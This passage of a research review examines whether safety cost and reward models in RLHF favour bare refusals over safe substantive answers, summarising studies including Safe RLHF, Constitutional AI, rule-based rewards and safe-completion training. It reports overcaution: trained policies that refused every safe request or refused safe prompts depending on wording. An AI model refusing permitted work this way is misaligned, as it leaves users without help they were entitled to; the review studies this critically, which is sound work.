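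Pandit and colleagues present the examples as cases where the cost model diverged from expert judgement, so they can't show how common such errors are. They also give little evidence of how the cost model scores useful answers, since neither response tells the user much.

Together, the two sources suggest that cost models may score bare refusals as safer than refusals that give reasons. A one-line apology contains the stock phrases and none of the alarming words, while a refusal that explains the danger may contain both. This would conflict with the annotation guide for Safe RLHF, which favours the explanation.

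### A replacement trained on labels alone

Pandit and colleagues built their own cost model to remove the sensitivity to keywords. They started from Llama 2 7B Chat, retrained its last six layers and added an output layer. The new model scores the locksmith reply 0.05 and the refusal 0.35, so both now count as safe.

The researchers report about 92% agreement with human safety judgements and scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on XSTest, which they describe as matching human-like behaviour. These figures are encouraging about false alarms, but if they measure correct labels, they can't be compared directly with the 35.2% from RewardBench, because a model can label two responses safe and still score one well below the other.

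A different problem is that Pandit and colleagues tell annotators to mark a response unsafe if it contains any information that could cause harm or help someone break the law, whatever the user's intent. They say they put absolute safety first and leave questions of intent to later work.

The safe substantive answer to the question about over-the-counter medicines warns that too much paracetamol damages the liver. Someone could misuse that fact, so a strict annotator would have to label the answer unsafe. A bare refusal contains nothing to misuse, so it would be labeled safe. A cost model that learned this rule perfectly would give the refusal a lower cost, even without relying on a shortcut.

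The rule doesn't account for the harm that withholding a warning can cause, though one defence of it is that a chatbot can't check why someone is asking. XSTest is unlikely to expose this problem, because it tests questions such as how to close a frozen program, and the answers are useless to an attacker. The replacement could therefore do well on XSTest and still favour refusals on sensitive questions that deserve an answer.

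### The four-response test

A direct test would score four types of response to the same prompts: a bare refusal, a reasoned refusal, a safe substantive answer and unsafe compliance. The possible explanations predict different results.

| What the score responds to | Expected order, from lowest cost to highest |
|---|---|
| Harm alone | Both refusals and the safe answer about equal; unsafe compliance far above |
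| The annotation guide's ranking | Safe answer and reasoned refusal; bare refusal; unsafe compliance |
| Stock refusal phrases | Both refusals; safe answer; unsafe compliance |
| Alarming words | Bare refusal; reasoned refusal and safe answer; unsafe compliance |

The last two explanations both predict that the bare refusal will be rated safest, but they predict different ratings for the reasoned refusal. The reasoned refusal should therefore come in two versions, one that names the danger and one that offers other help without alarming words. The safe answer also needs two versions, and all the longer responses should be similar in length so that the model can't rank them by length.

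The prompts should include real dual-use questions, like the one about medicines, as well as questions that only sound dangerous. People who don't know the purpose of the test should rate the harm in each response. Without their ratings, nobody could tell whether a gap in cost scores reflected a real difference in risk, or whether the size of the gap was justified.

About 200 prompts would be enough to detect a modest gap. If scores vary as much as they did for ordinary chat, and the scores of the two responses to a prompt vary independently, the average gap would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The two scores probably rise and fall together, which would make the margin smaller.

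The test should cover the cost models from all three rounds and the unified one. Pairs of two safe responses became more common with each round, so the later models had more chances to learn the guide's ranking. If they still favour bare refusals, a shortage of safe comparisons is a less likely cause. Testing Pandit and colleagues' model would show whether training on labels alone changes the order. Its scores should be read before the final sigmoid, which squeezes the scores of all clearly safe responses towards zero.

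Scoring the same responses with the reward model would show when the preference matters for training. Since Safe RLHF in effect values a response at R − λC, a refusal with the lower cost and the lower reward overtakes the safe answer when:

λ > (R(answer) − R(refusal)) / (C(answer) − C(refusal))

The threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83, for the invented scores used earlier, where the refusal had reward −2 and cost −8 and the answer had reward 3 and cost −2. A larger cost gap would lower the threshold, and a larger reward gap would raise it.

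Scoring 200 prompts with six responses each should take well under an hour per model, since Lambert and colleagues needed about 12 hours per model for roughly 20,000 pairs. Most of the work would be writing the responses and having people judge them. The 250 should-answer pairs offer a quicker start, because Lambert and colleagues released the scores behind their results. Those scores would show how large the gaps are and whether the stock refusal they inserted scores lower than the refusals that chat models wrote.

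## Training studies that change the data or the scoring rule

A chatbot's behaviour after training is indirect evidence about the score used to train it. If a cost model assigns bare refusals a much lower cost than safe answers, a policy trained against it should gradually refuse more often, and changing the score should change the policy's refusal rate.

The reverse inference, from a policy that refuses too often to a scorer that favors refusals, is weaker because a policy can refuse too often for reasons unrelated to the scorer. It may have learned to refuse from example responses in an earlier stage of training, or most of its training prompts may have deserved a refusal. A policy also learns only from responses it produces, so if it never writes a good answer about dangerous combinations of medicines, the scorer cannot reward one. The most informative studies therefore change one thing,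 such as the comparison data, and keep the rest of the training fixed.

### Safe RLHF's gain in helpfulness

Dai and colleagues used Safe RLHF to make Alpaca-7B both safer and more helpful over three rounds of training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also preferred the final model for helpfulness, putting it 364 points above Alpaca-7B on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into scores. By the usual formula, that means winning about 89% of comparisons. GPT-4's ratings gave a lead of 245 points, or about 80%.

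These figures make it unlikely that the model had fallen back on one-line apologies. About half of all responses changed from harmful to harmless. In the team's serial-killer example, the harmful response counts as more helpful than the refusal. If raters judged helpfulness the same way, only replacing harmful answers with apologies would have lowered the model's helpfulness ratings.

However, the gain doesn't show that the final model gave safe substantive answers. Alpaca-7B is a weak model, and some raters may have given it no credit for helping with a crime. A refusal that explains the law and suggests where to get help could then easily beat Alpaca's answers. The final model's published responses are refusals of that kind. The model therefore probably didn't need bare refusals to reach a low cost, but it may still have needed to refuse. The main results don't include a count of refusals.

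The gain is also weak evidence of how the cost model ranked safe responses, because the policy was trained on R − λC. Even if bare refusals had the lowest cost, their low reward could have kept the policy from producing them. In the invented example used earlier, the refusal's cost is six points lower than the safe answer's, but its combined score is still lower at λ = 0.5. Safe RLHF also lowers λ once the average cost meets its limit, which reduces the influence of any bias in the cost model. In the third round, the policy's responses moved towards higher reward while most of them stayed below zero cost. A biased cost model with a small λ would produce the same pattern as an unbiased one.

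### What happened when cost dominated

A better test of the cost model is to train a policy almost entirely to reduce cost, with very little weight on reward. Dai and colleagues came close to this when they replaced the adjustable λ with a fixed weight on cost and tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. At a weight of 100, a cost difference of 0.1 counts as much as a reward difference of 10.

Dai and colleagues found that fixed weights of 5, 10 and 100 on the cost improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, while weights of 0.01 and 0.5 did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable λ. The loss of helpfulness at high weights is what one would expect if unhelpful refusals had the lowest costs.

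A cost model that scored refusals and safe answers equally could have produced the same result. With almost no weight on the reward, training would do little to favour useful answers, and a refusal is easier to learn than a careful answer because the same few sentences work for every request. The responses from the policy trained at a weight of 100 would help to distinguish these explanations. If many of them were safe and informative, the cost model would be unlikely to score refusals much better than safe answers. If nearly all were refusals, someone would still have to compare the cost model's scores for them with its scores for safe answers to the same prompts.

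Using a plain safety classifier as the cost produced weaker gains in harmlessness, which is mild evidence against the shortcut. If the classifier had learned simply that apologies are safe, the policy could have scored well by refusing everything, and raters would probably have judged the resulting model very harmless. That evidently didn't happen. The evidence is only mild because the policy might instead have added apologies to harmful text, or the classifier's scores might have been too flat to guide training.

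### Changing who judges evasive replies

Bai and colleagues believed that their earlier assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. Their method, Constitutional AI, replaces the crowdworkers in the harmlessness part of training with a language model given about ten written principles.

A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. It then criticises each answer against one of a set of principles and rewrites it, and the researchers fine-tune a model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and a language model uses a principle to pick the better response in each pair. The researchers train the scorer for reinforcement learning on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness.

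In one published example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the first answer recommends an app. The rewrite calls the plan an invasion of privacy, advises against it and mentions possible legal trouble. It declines the request without an apology or "I can't". Training on responses like this would give a scorer examples of harmless text without the stock phrases, one of the things missing from the data in the two-feature example.

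Crowdworkers still judged the finished models, but with a new instruction to prefer the less evasive response when two were equally harmless. This instruction applied only to the evaluation, because the language model produced the harmlessness labels for training.

Bai and colleagues say the annotators' rule for ties explains why a model trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness didn't lead a helpfulness-only model by more on harmlessness. If they are right, whether a refusal ranks above a safe answer depends partly on that rule. Scorers trained on judgements made under the old and new instructions would then rank refusals differently, even if neither had learned a shortcut. The researchers don't compare the same responses under both sets of instructions, which would have measured the effect.

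Workers preferred the new assistant to the ones trained on human harmlessness labels, and it was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show that the workers' labels had caused the evasiveness, because the new assistant's training also used the rewrites and the written principles. The tie rule also favoured an assistant designed to explain its refusals.

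### A reward model that led to refusing everything

The clearest evidence that comparison data can cause over-refusal comes from a mistake at OpenAI. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes a reward model trained mostly on helpfulness comparisons, with safety comparisons making up only 1% of the data. The first policy trained against it achieved a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the paper's evaluation set.

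The researchers traced the problem to a shortage of low-rated refusals among the responses to safe requests. Annotators collected four responses to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. They were told to collect a variety of responses, but not how often to include a refusal in the set for a safe request. Only a third of the sets for safe requests included a low-rated refusal, so the data contained three times as many highly rated refusals as poorly rated ones.

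To correct this, the team replaced one of the weaker responses to each safe request in the data with a refusal from a list of about 50. A policy trained with the corrected data no longer refused everything. The researchers describe no other change to the data, so this is much closer to a controlled experiment than a comparison of finished models from different companies is.

Mu and colleagues also found that the faulty reward model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same average score as helpful answers. This near-tie was enough for the policy to refuse everything, without refusals having to score highest.

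A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose an answer to a safe request scores 5 and a refusal scores 4.9, while on an unsafe request a refusal scores 5 and compliance scores −5. If both kinds of request are equally common, a policy that always refuses averages 4.95. A policy that answers every safe request but mistakes 2% of the unsafe ones for safe, and complies with them, averages 4.90. Refusing everything scores higher because it loses only 0.1 points on each safe request and avoids the 10-point loss from complying with an unsafe one.

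Likewise, a cost model that measured only harm would correctly give refusals and safe answers nearly equal scores, and the policy would depend on the reward model for an incentive to answer. The system could then refuse too often because helpfulness had too little weight, even if the cost model were unbiased.

OpenAI's remedy may also be harder to apply to a cost model. Its annotators could give a refusal of a safe request a low rating because it was unhelpful. Annotators who judge only harm have no reason to do so, unless their guide ranks informative safe responses above bare refusals, as the *BeaverTails* guide does. The remedy also does not separate the effect of refusal wording from the effect of not answering, because each added response both used a refusal phrase and failed to answer the request.

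### Rules that depend on the request

Mu and colleagues' main proposal adds a second score to the reward model's. Its rules sort requests by the response they deserve:

- **Hard refusal:** For requests such as advice on committing a crime, the ideal response is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- **Soft refusal:** For requests about methods of self-harm, the response should acknowledge the user's emotional state but still decline.
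- **Compliance:** Safe requests deserve a full answer, including safe requests on sensitive subjects, such as classifying a piece of hateful text.

Rules for each type refer to simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The extra score is a weighted sum of these probabilities and of a few combinations of them:

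total score = reward model's score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

The researchers generated four responses of different quality to each training prompt and fitted the weights so that a better response's total score was at least 1 higher than a worse one's. For a request that deserves a hard refusal, for example, a polite refusal had to outscore a judgmental one, and both had to outscore the forbidden content.

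These rules correct an overcautious reward model by making the value of a refusal depend on the request. A response that includes "I can't help with that" scores higher if the user is planning a burglary and lower if the user wants a text classified. Where a refusal is right, the rules also reward an apology. Over-refusals fell by 16 percentage points when the team added the rules to the reward model trained on the corrected human data.

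The main experiment added the rules to a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

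F1 here combines the two percentages and is high only when both are high. The model trained on human feedback was the safest, but it refused about 15% of the safe requests even after the correction. The model trained with rules was slightly less safe but avoided most of those refusals.

The 1.3-point lead over helpfulness-only training is less certain. The standard errors of the two results are 0.8 and 0.7, so chance could explain it. The F1 scores also don't reflect a large difference in risk. On unsafe prompts from real conversations, the helpfulness-only model produced unsafe content about 31% of the time, compared with 4% for the rule-based model and 0.2% for the model trained on human comparisons.

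Further experiments by Mu and colleagues show that over-refusal can have causes other than the scoring rule. Changing the proportion of training requests that deserved a refusal, while keeping the rules the same, moved the policy along a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Policies also refused more when the team skipped the initial fine-tuning on ideal responses.

Over-refusals also became more common with smaller graders, although the written rules stayed the same. The smallest grader judged statements about responses correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%. A grader can therefore encourage refusals because it is bad at recognising the features it is supposed to reward.

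### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI later changed how the two scores combine. In the safe-completion training of Yuan and colleagues, one model scores safety from 0 to 1, another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the policy receives the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A response that fully complies with the content policy earns the maximum safety score. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving good reasons for declining and offering useful alternatives. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a bare refusal gets the maximum safety score but still loses to another response.

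| Response to a sensitive question | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Safe, high-level answer | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

Multiplying the scores also limits the damage from a safety scorer that favours refusals. Suppose it wrongly lowered the safe answer's safety score from 1 to 0.7. The answer would still earn 0.56, compared with the refusal's 0.10, and its safety score would have to fall below 0.125 for the refusal to score higher. R − λC lacks this protection because costs have no lower bound, so a wide enough gap in cost can outweigh any difference in reward.

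Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training, using two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. Both versions had the same architecture and amount of safety training. Each version answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times, and a language model graded the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe as the refusal-trained version on benign and malicious prompts.

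On a scale from 1 to 4, the gains in helpfulness were small on benign and dual-use prompts but exceeded one point on malicious prompts. The scale gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to a response with safety education or advice on well-being, so replacing bare refusals with reasoned ones would account for most of the gain. The model seems to have improved mainly at declining, and less at answering questions the other version had refused.

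A test on 620 biology prompts is more relevant to safe substantive answers, because answers to many legitimate biology questions could also help someone cause harm. Helpfulness rose by about half a point on these prompts, with no loss of safety.

Human reviewers reached similar conclusions. Yuan and colleagues showed them pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour but did not give them OpenAI's content policy. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other version more helpful in 30%, and called the rest ties.

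OpenAI's released models showed a similar pattern. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, was 9 percentage points safer than the refusal-trained o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. o3's refusals could depend heavily on a request's wording. In one example, it fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture, but gave a bare refusal when the same question opened with "Tell me how to".

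The controlled experiment's results can't be attributed to multiplication alone, because the safe-completion version also learned from different example responses. These showed it how to give a full answer, a restricted answer or a refusal with alternatives. The company had also revised its policy on illicit behaviour so that a response breaks the rules only if it would make harm materially easier. Under the revised policy, a general answer can earn full safety credit in cases where the earlier policy called for a refusal.

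None of this shows whether the safety scorer scored refusals higher than equally safe answers. The product rewards useful answers even if the scorer is moderately biased, so good results don't rule out such a bias.

### Separating the refusal from the reasons

A policy can learn to over-refuse without a scorer. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on example responses, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They used 1,024 ordinary requests with answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. They split each refusal into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the explanation that followed.

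They then trained the same models on the statement alone, the reasons alone or both. The table gives the share of safe XSTest prompts each model answered, counting evasive or partial answers as refusals.

| Base model | Statement only | Reasons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 75% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 68% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 65% | 37% |

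Models trained on reasons alone answered far more of the safe prompts in every case. They usually still declined harmful requests, by explaining the danger or the law without saying that they couldn't help. On one set of harmful requests, Llama and Mistral each complied 6% of the time, compared with 2% and 0% when trained on both parts. The increase largely disappeared when GPT-5.1 judged the responses. The models resisted attempts to trick them into harmful answers about equally well under both kinds of training.

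Length doesn't explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, about as long as a refusal statement, models trained on them still answered many more safe prompts than models trained on the statements. Reasons that named the requested action worked better than general ones. Llama answered 80% of the safe XSTest prompts with the specific reasons and 66% with the general ones.

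Kim and Kim also varied how the safety responses in the training data began. Across two sets of safe prompts, Llama answered 65% after training on reasons alone and 40% when a refusal statement came first. It answered 45% when "Thank you for asking!" replaced the refusal statement, so most of the drop came from giving every safety response a fixed opening, whatever the opening said. Replacing the original refusal statements with 15 different ones raised the share from 40% to 55%.

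The researchers also added refusal statements only when a harmful request contained a particular word, such as "shoot" or "steal". These models answered fewer safe questions containing that word, with drops of 6 to 24 percentage points. Each test had just 50 questions, so the strength of the evidence varies by word. The 16-point drop for "shoot" didn't appear in the models trained with other words. For "money", the drop was 24 points, but models trained with other words also showed a drop of 18 points.

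These results concern policies, not scorers. A policy writes from left to right, so once it has produced "I'm sorry", a refusal is the likely continuation, whereas a scorer processes the complete response before it outputs a score. In these experiments, Llama answered 39% of the safe XSTest prompts when the training refusals opened with the statement and 60% when they ended with it. Part of the effect may therefore come from how policies generate text and may not occur in a cost model.

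The effect of repetition could carry over to cost models more easily. A phrase that appears in every safe response to a harmful request is an easy signal for any network to learn, whether it predicts the next word or scores the whole text. The benefit of varied wording also fits the finding that guard models trained on more varied safe responses relied less on refusal phrases. Training cost models on the same four versions of the data would test this directly.

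### Retraining reward models on their errors

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, change the scorer with a method called REFORM. It searches for responses that a reward model scores wrongly and adds them to the model's training data. They trained their reward models on comparisons from Anthropic's data and *BeaverTails*, and higher scores mean better responses.

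The method searches for good responses with bad scores using a policy trained to write good responses. At each step, it takes the policy's five most likely next words or word fragments and picks one that lowers the reward while keeping the text readable. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, helps find bad responses with good scores. The researchers ran this search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. They added the errors they found to the training data with the correct rankings, then retrained the reward model from scratch on about 10% more data.

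The search found refusals with surprisingly low scores. In one example, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers and manipulate the market. Two harmful answers scored 3.3 and 2.1, while a refusal scored −1.2, so refusals don't always score higher than harmful answers. But this refusal was full of misspellings and misplaced capitals, and the search had selected it for its low score, so the example doesn't show how often ordinary refusals score below harmful answers.

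Other examples show the scores before and after retraining:

| Request | Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to rob a petrol station | Harmful instructions | −13.4 | −4.8 |
| What crack cocaine is | Factual answer | −19.6 | +6.1 |
| How to profit by manipulating public records | Refusal with legal reasons | −11.8 | +5.7 |
| How an environmental regulator should handle offers of favours | Ethical advice | −11.2 | +9.0 |

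Before retraining, the factual answer about crack cocaine scored below instructions for a robbery, even though it is the kind of safe, substantive answer that a biased scorer would undervalue. This ranking is limited evidence of bias, because a model trained only on comparisons has no common scale for different prompts. The changes in score are better evidence. The three safe responses gained between 17 and 26 points and the robbery instructions gained about 9, so retraining did more than raise every score by the same amount.

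A penalty for alarming words fits the original scores better than a bonus for declining. The refusal about public records, which repeats words such as "abuse" and "manipulate", scored slightly lower than the ethical advice. Pandit and colleagues suspected the same cause when the Safe RLHF cost model assigned a positive cost to a warning. But the refusal about public records opens with a plain "No" and lacks the usual stock phrases, and the researchers selected these examples by hand. They also don't give a score for refusing the question about crack cocaine, which would show whether the factual answer ranked below a refusal.

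After retraining, the model ranked 67.01% of 512 test pairs from *BeaverTails* correctly, down from 68.75%, a difference small enough to be chance. Pathmanathan and Huang also found that the retrained models were more robust on average when responses were made wordier or when harmful words were repeated, misspelled or put in capitals. They didn't test added refusal wording, so the improvement may not extend to it.

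Their tests of policies trained with the new scores can't detect over-refusal either. They measured usefulness on a harmfulness scale from 5, for fulfilling a harmful request, to 1, for declining completely, so a policy that refused every request would get the best possible mark.
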